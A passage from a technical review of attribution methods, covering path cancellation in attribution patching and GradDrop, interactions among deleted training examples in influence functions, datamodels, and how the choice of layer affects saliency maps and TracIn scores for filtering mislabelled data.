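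In a second experiment, they looked for circuits behind subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They built these circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to split a model's activations into more interpretable directions. Circuits from RelP were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, though RelP needs only one backward pass. For circuits of ordinary neurons, RelP did somewhat better than integrated gradients. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance on the task, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half.

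These methods require someone to choose rules for each architecture, whereas ordinary gradients work on any differentiable model. Edin and colleagues had no AttnLRP results for the Gemma models because nobody had implemented the method for those models. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP only on models of up to 7 billion parameters and on tasks with one-word answers and a natural second prompt.

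### Effects that cancel along different paths

A component's direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers can also nearly cancel. Suppose an attention head raises the right answer's score by 1.0 directly, and a later layer responds by lowering it by 0.9, so the head's total effect is 0.1. If attribution patching gets the direct effect right but overestimates the indirect one by 11%, it computes $1.0 - 0.999 = 0.001$, which is 99% below the true total.

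An 11% error in the other direction would give 0.199, about twice the true effect, but a check with activation patching would correct that.

Kramár and colleagues trace the problem to how a gradient combines paths. Because of the residual stream, a component's effect can pass through any set of later layers or skip them all, and the gradient is the sum of the gradients along all of these paths. The backward pass gives only the total, so a small gradient can hide large positive and negative terms that cancel. The gradient for an input word is also a sum over paths to the output, so cancellation should affect input attribution in transformers as well, but Kramár and colleagues measured it only for components.

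Their remedy, GradDrop, breaks the cancellation by removing one layer at a time from the backward pass. For each layer $\ell$, it sets the gradient through that layer's output to zero and computes a new estimate $\hat I_\ell$ for every component. Paths through the layer disappear from the estimate, and all others stay as they were. With $L$ layers, the final score for a single pair of prompts is

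$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_\ell\big|.$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because a component has no effect when its own layer is dropped. If a component's only effect is a direct effect of 0.1, its score therefore stays at 0.1.

Suppose the head in the example belongs to a 12-layer model, and its indirect effect passes through layer 9. Dropping layer 9 leaves the direct effect of 1.0. Dropping the head's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.001 as before. The score is $1.01/11 = 0.092$, about 90 times the original estimate. It is close to the true effect of 0.1 only by coincidence, because the same head in a 36-layer model would score 0.030. GradDrop ranks the head high enough for someone to check it, but doesn't measure the size of the head's effect.

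It can also fail if the positive and negative effects pass through the same layer, because dropping that layer removes both. Kramár and colleagues think this is unlikely to hide the cancellation at every layer, but they base that view on intuition and experiments rather than a proof.

In Pythia-12B, on the prompts about Barcelona and Beijing, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that attribution patching had underrated most. To check that cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. This ratio is 10 for the head in the example. For the three most important neurons that GradDrop recovered, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with a direct effect. The first two ratios fit the cancellation explanation well. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between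 indirect paths.

In the paper's experiments, GradDrop either reduced the number of missed components or left it unchanged. It takes one extra backward pass per layer, and reusing intermediate results cuts that number by about half. For some models and prompts, these upfront passes use more compute than the better ranking saves.

GradDrop may also reveal some self-repair. If a later layer compensates for a missing component, the estimate that leaves out that layer shows the component's effect without that compensation. Kramár and colleagues expect this to help somewhat but didn't test it.

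They recommend leaving GradDrop out when scoring edges. Edge scores already separate a component's connections, so the effects of 1.0 and −0.9 would appear as two large scores on different edges. Adding GradDrop would also multiply much of the computation by about half the number of layers. Effects can still cancel within a single edge's score, however, because the edge's gradient sums over paths that divide further downstream.

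## Groups of training examples whose effects do not add

Training examples interact too, even in a model as simple as an average. Suppose a model's only parameter $\theta$ is the mean of ten numbers, five ones and five zeros, so $\theta = 0.5$. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, the influence function predicts that deleting a 1 shifts the mean by $(0.5 - 1)/10 = -0.05$. Summing this over all five ones predicts a shift of −0.25, but deleting them leaves only zeros, so the mean actually shifts by −0.5.

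Exact single effects would hardly help. Deleting one 1 lowers the mean to 4/9, a shift of −0.056, and five such shifts add up to only −0.28. Each deletion leaves fewer numbers to average, so the next one has a larger effect. If a group $S$ contains $k$ of the $n$ numbers, the true shift is

$$\hat\theta_{-S} - \hat\theta = \frac{1}{n-k}\sum_{i\in S}(\hat\theta - z_i).$$

The summed influence has a factor of $1/n$ where the true effect has $1/(n-k)$, so the true effect is $n/(n-k)$ times as large. This ratio is 2 in the example, 1.33 when a quarter of the data is removed, and 1.01 when one percent is removed.

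The factor is the same for all groups of $k$ numbers, so it doesn't change how groups of equal size rank. It arises because deleting $k$ numbers reduces the curvature of the summed training loss (its Hessian) from $n$ to $n-k$, while the influence function still uses $n$. With several parameters, the curvature can fall by a much larger fraction in one direction than in another. Suppose a model estimates two separate means, one from 90 numbers and one from 10. Deleting five numbers shifts the first mean by 1.06 times the predicted amount, but deleting five shifts the second by twice the predicted amount. If the predicted shifts were 0.3 and 0.2, the true shifts would be 0.32 and 0.4, so the predictions would rank the two groups in the wrong order.

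### Copies and near-copies

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derive the exact effect of deleting training examples in linear regression. It depends on an example's leverage $h$, which measures how strongly the example's own label affects the model's prediction for it. If the influence function predicts that deleting an example will change a test prediction by $v$, the actual change is $v/(1-h)$. Deleting all $c$ identical copies of the example changes the test prediction by $cv/(1-ch)$.

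Suppose a training example appears twice, each copy has a leverage of 0.45, and $v$ is the influence estimate for one copy. Deleting one copy changes the prediction by $1.8v$, and deleting both changes it by $20v$. Leave-one-out retraining would therefore give each copy a modest score even though the pair has a large effect. Adding the two influence estimates gives $2v$, a tenth of the true effect of deleting both.

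In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how near-duplicates affect a record's self-influence, the difference in its loss between models that had and had not trained on it. Their dataset had 1,000 unique question-and-answer records and 100 questions that each appeared with five versions of the answer, four of them with one word fragment replaced at random. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of these 1,500 records. Self-influence averaged 1.410 for unique records and 0.495 for those with near-duplicates.

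The near-duplicated answers were nevertheless easier to extract. When Meeus and colleagues prompted the models with the questions, the outputs' overlap with the true answers (BLEU, on a 0 to 1 scale) was 0.363 for near-duplicated records and 0.070 for unique ones. Someone who used self-influence to check for privacy risks would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Self-influence was measured here without gradients, so better gradient estimates wouldn't correct the error. The ratio of a record's largest influence to its second largest did separate the two kinds of record, at 9.1 for unique records and 1.3 for near-duplicated ones.

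The problem may grow with scale. According to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), texts with the same meaning but different wording produce increasingly similar gradients as language models become more capable. Removing near-identical texts from the training data would then leave many texts that still act as duplicates.

Two copies of a training example resemble the inputs of an OR gate, because either can be enough to support a prediction. The comparison works best for all-or-nothing outcomes, such as whether the model can answer a question that needs a single fact. With a continuous outcome such as the loss, deleting one copy usually has some effect, because it halves the weight on that example. The gradient is exact for removing one input of an OR gate, but in the regression example the influence function underestimates the effect of even a single deletion. Deleting an example also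 changes the trained model, and with it the effect of every remaining example, whereas changing an input leaves the OR gate itself the same.

### Summed influence against retraining

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested sums of individual influence estimates on logistic regression with five datasets, including spam filtering, hospital readmissions and handwritten digits. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. Most groups consisted of similar examples, which they expected to make the estimates as inaccurate as possible. They then retrained the model without each group.

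The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 to 0.99, although the errors in size were often large. The sums usually had the right sign but were too small, except for groups whose removal lowers the test loss. This may be because, in Koh and colleagues' error formula, the curvature of the test loss adds a positive term, which makes a rise larger than predicted and a fall smaller. When one *adds* a group to the training data, summed influence tends to be too large. For example, adding five more ones to the ten numbers raises the mean by 0.167, while the sum predicts 0.25.

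Recomputing the Hessian without the deleted group removes most of the error. This correction, known as a Newton step, is exact for squared loss, so it gives −0.5 for the ten numbers. But it requires solving a new system of equations for each group.

Nothing guarantees the high correlations. Koh and colleagues constructed data on which the summed influence and the Newton estimate have opposite signs, and they left open why the approximation works so much better on real datasets. They also didn't test neural networks. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, report that influence functions are often inaccurate even for logistic regression when the model has at least as many parameters as training examples. Their rescaled version is more accurate, takes little extra computation, and can detect a type of data poisoning that ordinary influence functions miss.

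A high correlation over many groups also doesn't guarantee finding the most influential group, because the largest errors occur for high-leverage examples. Hu and colleagues studied an adaptive search that repeatedly deletes the highest-scoring example, retrains, and rescores the rest. It found more influential groups than a single ranking did in linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network. The search can still miss a pair of copies, because if another example has a larger effect on its own, it deletes that one first and never reconsiders the choice.

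### Two second-order corrections

Either of the influence function's two linear approximations, for the parameters and for the test loss, can have a second-order correction.

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, correct the parameter shift. Let $U$ be the deleted group, $p$ its share of the training data, $s$ the ordinary prediction of the parameter shift, $H$ the average Hessian over all training examples, and $H_U$ the average over the group. For a deletion, their estimate is

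$$\hat\theta_{-U} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{s}{1-p} + \frac{p}{(1-p)^2}\,\big(H^{-1}H_U - I\big)\,s.$$

They state their theorem for raising the group's weight. Deletion reverses the sign of the first-order part but not that of the second-order part. The factor $1/(1-p)$, which equals $n/(n-k)$, appears because they redistribute the group's weight over the remaining examples. The extra term depends on how the group's curvature differs from that of the whole dataset, and it contains interactions because it multiplies each example's curvature by the gradients of the others.

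In the example with ten numbers, the two curvatures are equal, so the extra term is zero and the estimate is exactly −0.5. When five examples are deleted from the smaller set in the model with two means, the estimate is 1.55 times the ordinary estimate, while the true shift is twice the ordinary estimate.

Basu and colleagues tested the correction on handwritten digits with logistic regression. When they deleted over 36% of the data, it almost always improved the correlation between the estimated effects and those measured by retraining by more than 40%. The improvement was small for small random groups, but it was at least 15% for groups of images of the same digit at every size they tried. On a neural network with two hidden layers, the estimates had no significant correlation with retraining and were too low, with or without the correction.

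*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* instead corrects the step from the parameters to the test loss. Write $f$ for the test loss, $H_f$ for its Hessian with respect to the parameters, and $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta)$ for the shift that example $i$ causes, before dividing by $n$. The estimated effect of deleting $S$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla f^{\top}u_i + \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}u_i^{\top}H_f\,u_j.$$

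The second sum has one term for each pair of examples. In logistic regression, the pair term is typically positive for similar examples with the same label, which are redundant, and negative for similar examples with different labels, which together help locate the boundary between the classes.

This correction does not fix the error in the parameter shift. If $f$ is the test loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$ in the example with ten numbers, deleting the ones raises the loss by 0.375. The ordinary estimate of this increase is 0.125, and adding the pair terms brings the estimate only to 0.156. Using Basu and colleagues' shift in both parts of the formula would give exactly 0.375.

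In experiments on groups of similar examples, however, the pair terms gave the highest rank correlation with retraining for each of six combinations of dataset and model, exceeding the ordinary sum's correlation by up to 0.67. Basu and colleagues' term was unstable, and combining it with the pair terms either changed the results little or made them substantially worse. The paper's explanation is that a deep network's parameters may not change smoothly as the weights on the training examples change, whereas the test loss is a smooth function of the parameters.

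The paper also used the pair terms to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, taking 5% of about 270,000 examples for each of seven tasks. The method adds one example at a time and penalizes those that overlap with earlier choices. The fine-tuned models averaged 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random selection, 61.2 for LESS and 57.3 for ordinary influence scores. On school mathematics problems, the interaction-aware method reached 52.7%, compared with 46.8% for random selection and 19.4% for ordinary influence. Selecting texts similar to the test problems did better, at 58.4%. Since the ordinary scores came from the same pipeline, the comparison isolates the benefit of the pair terms for selection. It doesn't show that the estimated group effects are accurate at this scale. Testing that would require deleting groups and retraining.

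Even small tests of interactions require a lot of retraining. *LoRIF* deleted 50 examples one at a time, and deleting every pair of them as well would take another 61,250 runs.

Most methods still add up individual scores. *STRIDE* (2026) explicitly assumes additivity and notes that gradient-based methods rely on it implicitly. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains that additivity is convenient because one can compute the scores once, sort them, and take the top of the list as the most influential group of any size.

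### Learning from many subsets

Another approach trains models on many subsets of the data and learns how the outcome depends on which examples are included. A linear datamodel, as in *Datamodels* (2022), predicts the outcome as a constant plus a fixed contribution from each example in the subset. *Data Shapley* (2019) computes Shapley values with the training examples as the players and the model's performance as the payoff. It rejects leave-one-out scores because they do not meet its conditions for dividing credit fairly.

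Both can credit duplicates that leave-one-out retraining misses, but neither shows which examples interact. For example, a model might answer a question correctly after training on either of two documents (OR), or only after training on both (AND).

| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score of each document | 0 | 1 |
| Data Shapley value of each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Datamodel weight of each, from subsets with 50% of the data | 0.5 | 0.5 |
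| Datamodel weight of each, from subsets with 90% of the data | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Loss of accuracy without both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values are the same for both questions, just as the integrated-gradients scores are the same for the corresponding gates. The datamodel's weights depend on the size of the subsets. They approach the leave-one-out scores as the subsets approach the full dataset, because the other document is then almost always present.

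On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the predictions of linear datamodels for new random subsets nevertheless corresponded almost perfectly to the average outputs of networks trained on those subsets. But random subsets rarely test redundancy. If a photograph has five near-copies, a random half of the data omits all five only about once in 32 draws. Hu and colleagues raise a related objection to the linear datamodeling score, a common benchmark that checks whether summed scores predict the outcomes of training on subsets. They point out that a method could do well on this benchmark because both assume that effects add.

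To represent interactions explicitly, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, use sums of products. Let $z_j$ be 1 if group $j$ is in the training data and 0 otherwise. One version of their model is

$$\hat v(z) = \sum_{r=1}^{R}\prod_{j=1}^{d}(\alpha_{rj} + \beta_{rj}z_j).$$

For $d$ groups, AND needs one product, $z_1z_2\cdots z_d$, and OR needs two, $1 - (1-z_1)(1-z_2)\cdots(1-z_d)$. The number of parameters grows with $dR$, while storing the outcome for every subset takes $2^d$ values.

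Heidari and colleagues tested this on a task they designed to contain strong interactions. A transformer had to combine three arithmetic steps, and the training data came in 24 groups, some redundant and some complementary. Two versions of their method predicted new outcomes better after 512 training runs than linear, polynomial and kernel models did after 1,024. The gain was smaller when they fine-tuned a model on factual associations, where their method explained 66.8% of the variance and a linear datamodel explained 57.9%.

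All of these methods require many training runs. Exact Shapley values require the outcome for every subset, and 24 groups already have 16.8 million subsets, so in practice researchers have to approximate the values. Meeus and colleagues trained 1,000 models to measure influence among 1,500 records. Heidari and colleagues needed fewer runs partly because they scored groups of examples, but group scores don't show which examples within a group matter.

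### Two kinds of Hessian

The influence function is a first-order estimate in the example weights, so it estimates a group's effect as the sum of its members' individual effects. Its Hessian contains second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the *parameters*, which are used only to compute $\partial\hat\theta/\partial w_i$, the parameter shift from changing an example's weight $w_i$. The influence function is therefore not a counterpart of Integrated Hessians, the method for pairs of inputs.

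Interactions between examples correspond to mixed second derivatives with respect to their *weights*. Applying the chain rule twice gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 f(\hat\theta(w))}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j} = \Big(\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial w_i}\Big)^{\!\top}H_f\,\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial w_j} + \nabla f^{\top}\,\frac{\partial^2\hat\theta}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}.$$

The term that contains $H_f$ is the pair term of the interaction-aware method, and Basu and colleagues approximate the term that contains the second derivative of $\hat\theta$. Like second-order methods for inputs, these corrections start from a second-order expansion in the parts being scored. For inputs, the mixed derivative comes directly from the network, while for training examples it also depends on how the solution to the training problem changes.

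Integrated Hessians also averages second derivatives along a path, whereas both corrections for training data use derivatives only at the model trained on all the data, which makes the corrections unreliable when redundancy is strong. For the two copies with leverage 0.45, Hu and colleagues' formula expands to $2v(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots)$, which sums to $20v$. A second-order estimate includes only the first two terms, which give $3.8v$. Averaging the first derivative as the copies' weight falls from one to zero would give the exact effect, but it would require retraining the model at each point on that path.

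## The layer at which the gradient is taken

Influence scores for large language models often use the gradients of only some layers, because computing and storing gradients for billions of parameters takes too much time and memory. The ranking of training examples then depends on which layers are used. Input and component scores also depend on depth, but for a different reason.

Suppose an input $x$ feeds a hidden unit $h = x^2$, and the output is $3h$. At $x = 1$, setting either $x$ or $h$ to zero lowers the output by 3. Gradient times input correctly gives $h$ a score of 3, but it gives $x$ a score of 6 because it treats the squaring step as linear too. A gradient taken deeper in the network approximates less of the network, but it also explains less, since the score for $h$ doesn't show what produced $h$.

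For training examples, the choice of layer leaves out part of a sum. If $g_l$ and $g_l'$ are the gradients of the training and test losses with respect to the parameters of layer $l$, the full dot product is

$$g\cdot g' = \sum_l g_l\cdot g_l'.$$

Suppose three layers contribute 0.2, −0.1 and 3.0 to one training example's score, and 0.5, 0.4 and −1.0 to another's. The first example has the higher total over all three layers (3.1 versus −0.1), but the second has the higher total over just the first two (0.9 versus 0.1).

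### Saliency methods compared at the same layer

Grad-CAM, a popular saliency method for images, weights the activations of the last convolutional layer by their gradients and enlarges the resulting map to image size. Its maps usually look much tidier than those of gradient times input, which people normally compute at the pixels. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele pointed out that this comparison is unfair because Grad-CAM explains only the final classification step. They therefore applied each method at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer of two image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18.

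The test images were two-by-two grids of photographs that the classifier had recognized with at least 99% confidence. A method's score is the share of its positive attribution that falls on the photograph of the class it is explaining, so an even spread scores 0.25. When applied at the input pixels, the gradient methods put almost as much positive attribution outside the right photograph as inside it. At the last convolutional layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM. A later version of the study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), also reports that the differences between some methods vanish at the same layer.

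In these grids, attribution outside the photograph of the class being explained can be legitimate, because the network may use features of one photograph as evidence for the class of another, such as when the two show different breeds of dog. Rao and colleagues therefore built a second test in which each photograph passes through the network separately and has its own classification head, so the other three can't affect the output. They also put a second photograph of the top-left class in the bottom-right corner.

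In the test on grids with disconnected regions, the two gradient methods were nearly perfect at every layer, because the gradient of the output with respect to a disconnected region is zero. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, because it averages gradients over all positions and so doesn't distinguish the photograph the output depends on from the other. The choice of layer explains nearly all of Grad-CAM's advantage over the gradient methods on ordinary grids, but not its errors on disconnected ones.

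Much of the difference between layers seems to come from noise at the pixel level. When Rao and colleagues blurred the pixel-level maps of integrated gradients on VGG11, the blurred maps scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores across images rose from 0.34 to 0.80. But the blur was 257 pixels wide and each photograph only 224, so this is evidence about which photograph mattered, not which part of it. Blurring also did not consistently improve gradient times input on ResNet18 or on a VGG11 with batch normalization. Rao and colleagues suggest that batch normalization scrambles the signs of the contributions, so summing them over nearby pixels no longer gives a meaningful total.

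### Gradients before and after a component

One can take the gradient in a transformer at the token embeddings, a component's output, or the next component's input. A gradient at the embeddings scores words and has to approximate the whole network.

The other two choices are closely related. Since every later component reads the output $z_u$ of a component $u$ from the residual stream, the chain rule gives

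$$\nabla_{z_u}M = \sum_{v}\nabla_{v}M,$$

where $v$ runs over the inputs of all later components and of the final output layer. After multiplying both sides by the change in $z_u$, the left side is the component's score and each term on the right is the score of one edge. Taking gradients at the next inputs therefore reveals effects that cancel in the component's total, but it doesn't improve the linear approximation.

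Computing the next step exactly and taking the gradient after it can improve the approximation. Kramár and colleagues' softmax fix does this by computing the attention weights exactly and taking the gradient with respect to them instead of the queries and keys. Repeating this up to the output would make the estimate exact, but each component would then need its own forward pass, as in activation patching.

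*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared edge scores with the measured effects of patching the same edges and found a weak relationship ($R^2$ = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, which the paper interprets as attribution patching doubling the true effects. But a least-squares slope equals the correlation, here about 0.52, times the ratio of the two standard deviations. That ratio is therefore close to 1, so the low slope mostly reflects the weak correlation. The paper does show an overestimate for one outlying edge. When it traced that edge's effect from the clean to the corrupted value, the curve flattened, so the slope at the clean end overstated the effect.

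### Accuracy at different depths

Gradients should be more accurate at layers near the output. Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the part of the network downstream of the patch, and that part is smaller when the patch is at a later layer.

The results in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) partly agree. The paper found that attribution patching generally estimated the effects of sparse autoencoder features well, though it sometimes underestimated them. The exceptions were the first MLP layer, where Nanda had also found poor estimates, and the early layers of the residual stream. Integrated gradients improved the estimates significantly.

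In the robot model π0.5, the errors showed the opposite pattern, mostly growing in later layers. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* and *Sparse Feature Circuits* study models with different architectures and patch units of different sizes, so comparing them doesn't show which difference reverses the pattern.

LayerNorm doesn't explain the pattern in GPT-2 Small, because removing it left the residual-stream estimates much the same at every depth. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports an average improvement of −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082. Because results differ so much between models, running a few activation patches at each depth is safer than relying on a general rule about early or late layers.

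### Why last-layer influence may fail

For training-data influence, the usual shortcut was to take the gradient only with respect to the last layer's weights. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is a poor choice because all training examples share those weights. By the last layer, the network has turned many different texts into similar activations, so nearly every example changes the same weights, some in one direction and some in the other. These changes can be large individually even though they mostly cancel. Most examples therefore get large positive or negative scores, and the ranking distinguishes poorly between them.

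A parameter can contribute to training examples' influence scores even when their effects on it cancel. The clearest case is a bias, a constant that the network adds whatever the input. In logistic regression, the gradient of the loss with respect to the bias is the residual. If two training examples have residuals of 0.5 and −0.5, their effects cancel and the bias doesn't change. But for a test example with a residual of 0.5, the bias contributes 0.25 to the first training example's score and −0.25 to the second's.

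Yeh and colleagues measure this with the cancellation ratio $C$. For the weights $W$ of a layer,

$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_c \eta_c\sum_i\lVert\nabla_W L(z_i,\theta_c)\rVert}{\sum_c\lVert W_{c+1} - W_c\rVert},$$

where $c$ runs over checkpoints and $i$ over training examples. The numerator adds up how hard the examples pull, and the denominator measures how far the weights move. A high ratio means that the pulls largely cancel. (This cancellation is between training examples, whereas the cancellation that GradDrop addresses is between paths through the network.)

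In a small convolutional network that sorts news articles into four topics, $C$ was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the other weights. Only 102 of the 21,222 parameters outside the embeddings were biases, but their gradient lengths summed to more than those of all the other weights.

To test the scores, Yeh and colleagues deleted the training examples scored as most helpful or most harmful for a test example and retrained the network. Deleting helpful examples should lower the probability of the correct class, and deleting harmful ones should raise it. When they left the biases out of TracIn, the fall grew from 0.036 to 0.065 and the rise from 0.011 to 0.046. They then compared layers, still leaving out the biases.

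| Layer used for TracIn | Average gradient cosine between examples | $C$ | Change after deleting helpful examples | Change after deleting harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 0.21 | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | – | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

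The two layers with low cancellation clearly did better, which fits the argument, but the evidence comes from one network with four layers. Using all layers also worked about as well as using only the first.

### TracIn on word embeddings

Yeh and colleagues therefore apply TracIn to the word embeddings alone. A text's loss has a nonzero gradient only for the embeddings of words it contains, so the dot product reduces to a sum over the words that both texts share:

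$$\text{TracIn-WE}(z,z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{w\in z\cap z_{\text{test}}}\nabla_{\theta_w}L(z)\cdot\nabla_{\theta_w}L(z_{\text{test}}).$$

Here $\theta_w$ is the embedding of word $w$, and the full method sums over checkpoints as TracIn does. The sum needs little computation even though BERT-base, a 110-million-parameter language model, has 23 million embedding parameters. It also shows which words are responsible for a score.

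This measure reflects the context of shared words as well as their number, because the gradients pass back through the whole network. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the gradients of "not" had a dot product of 0.34 for two examples that used it as an ordinary negation and had the same label. The dot product was −0.12 for two examples with different labels, and −0.05 when one of them used the phrase "not only". Texts with no words in common can still influence each other through the markers that begin and end every text.

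The deletion tests on larger models compared this method with last-layer TracIn and with a baseline that replaces the similarity between activations with word overlap. The table gives the average change in the correct class's probability after deleting helpful examples and after deleting harmful ones. The embedding scores are from a version that keeps only the ten positions in each text with the largest gradients.

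| Task and model | TracIn, last layer | Word overlap | TracIn, word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT | −0.013 / +0.023 | −0.067 / +0.063 | −0.099 / +0.151 |
| News topics, BERT | −0.021 / +0.028 | −0.090 / +0.072 | −0.174 / +0.131 |
| Sentence pairs, BERT | +0.006 / +0.026 | −0.004 / +0.005 | −0.198 / +0.169 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | +0.001 / +0.003 | −0.001 / +0.006 | −0.038 / +0.030 |

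The embeddings performed much better in every comparison. Word overlap explains some of this advantage on the first two tasks but almost none of it on the sentence pairs, where a single negation can reverse the label.

In another test, Yeh and colleagues considered only the 5,000 toxic-comment training examples with the least word overlap with the test comment. Scores from the embeddings still beat scores from the last layer, at −0.018 / +0.026 against −0.006 / +0.010, but the embeddings were fixed during training. When they were trained as usual, deleting examples by any method's scores didn't change the prediction.

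The tests on BERT and RoBERTa show that the last layer is a bad choice. They include no middle layers, so they can't show that the first layer is the best one. Yeh and colleagues also limit their claim about the last layer to models trained as a whole for classification, and it may not hold for models that generate text.

### Mislabelled data in larger models

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested the middle layers too. They used eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, with up to 4,500 training examples each, and flipped 20% of the labels. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B on this data with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Then they scored each training example by its average influence on a validation set, removed the 30% with the lowest scores, retrained,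 and measured test accuracy. They repeated this with ten random seeds.

Cancellation was lowest in the embeddings, as Yeh and colleagues had also found. The cancellation measure $C$, which equals 1 when nothing cancels, averaged 2.2 to 3.5 in the embeddings and 3.1 to 20.5 in the other layer groups. But $C$ hardly predicted which scores were useful. For the layer groups of the three models with reported values, its correlation with accuracy after filtering was between −0.3 and 0.3. If high cancellation reliably indicated poor scores, the correlation would be strongly negative.

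They also prove that adding a parameter with high cancellation can improve the scores. Suppose a clean and a mislabelled training example have gradients of 0.3 and −0.1 for one parameter, and 1 and −1 for another. The second pair cancels completely, so $C$ is infinite for that parameter. If the validation example has a gradient of 1 for both parameters, the first parameter alone separates the two training examples by 0.4, and both parameters together separate them by 2.4. The gradients cancel because the mislabelled example's gradient has the opposite sign to the clean one's, and the scores are meant to detect that difference.

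The theorem establishes only that such a validation example exists. If its gradient for the second parameter were −0.2, the two training examples would have the same score, 0.1. Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that cancellation can hurt as well as help. The proof therefore rules out $C$ as a universal criterion, but the weak correlations are the better evidence that it fails in practice.

The next table shows how often each layer group beat the others when TracIn used that group's gradients. The four attention groups divide each model's layers into quarters.

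| Layers | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| First quarter | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Second quarter | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Third quarter | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Last quarter | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Classification head | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Gradients from the classification head gave poor results throughout, as Yeh and colleagues would predict. The embeddings gave the best results only on RoBERTa-Large, the smallest model and the one most similar to those in the earlier study. In the larger models, early to middle attention layers were usually best. The other methods mostly showed the same pattern on the larger models, but on RoBERTa-Large, gradient cosine and DataInf, a fast approximation of influence functions, worked best with the later layers.

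On Llama-3.2 1B, no combination of layer and method beat removing 30% of the data at random. Many mislabelled examples had very high influence scores, so filtering kept them. In a follow-up, Vitel and Chhabra used only the LoRA matrices that had caught the most flipped labels, which were in the value projections of layers 8 and 9. Gradient cosine then beat random removal, but only when they also changed how they combined the scores. Choosing those matrices required knowing which labels were wrong, and someone cleaning real data wouldn't have that information.

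The best layers also depend on the task. Vitel and Chhabra tested whether training instructions of the same type as the test instruction received high scores in Qwen and Mistral. Early layers did poorly, and performance generally peaked around layers 20–24, well past the middle of both models.

### Averages, ranks and votes

Averaging influence over validation examples can hide a harmful training example, because one large positive score can outweigh many negative ones. In this example, A is mislabelled.

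| Training example | Influence on three validation examples | Average | Sum of ranks | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, −1, 10 | 2.67 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Averaging would remove B. Vitel and Chhabra propose two alternatives. For each combination of validation example and layer, *Rank* ranks the training examples by score, starting from 0 for the lowest, then adds up each training example's ranks. A and B tie under this method. *Vote* instead gives $k$ votes to the lowest-scoring training example for each combination, $k-1$ to the next, and so on down to zero, then removes the training examples with the most votes. With $k = 1$, *Vote* removes A. Both methods ignore validation examples that the model gets wrong.

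Voting moved TracIn on Mistral's classification head from rank 12 to a tie for first with ten other combinations of method, layer and aggregation. The choice of layer still affects test accuracy averaged over the eight tasks.

| Layers used for TracIn on Mistral 7B | Average | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| 0–7 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| 8–15 | 73.3 | 78.2 |
| 16–23 | 70.8 | 77.7 |
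| 24–31 | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| Classification head | 70.2 | 77.7 |

Removing examples at random gives 73.6, and removing all the examples with flipped labels plus some clean ones gives 81.9. The best layers beat the worst by 5 points with averaging and by about 1 point with voting. Even the worst layers with voting beat the best result from averaging. The head's gradients evidently contained most of the information needed to find the mislabelled examples, and averaging obscured it.

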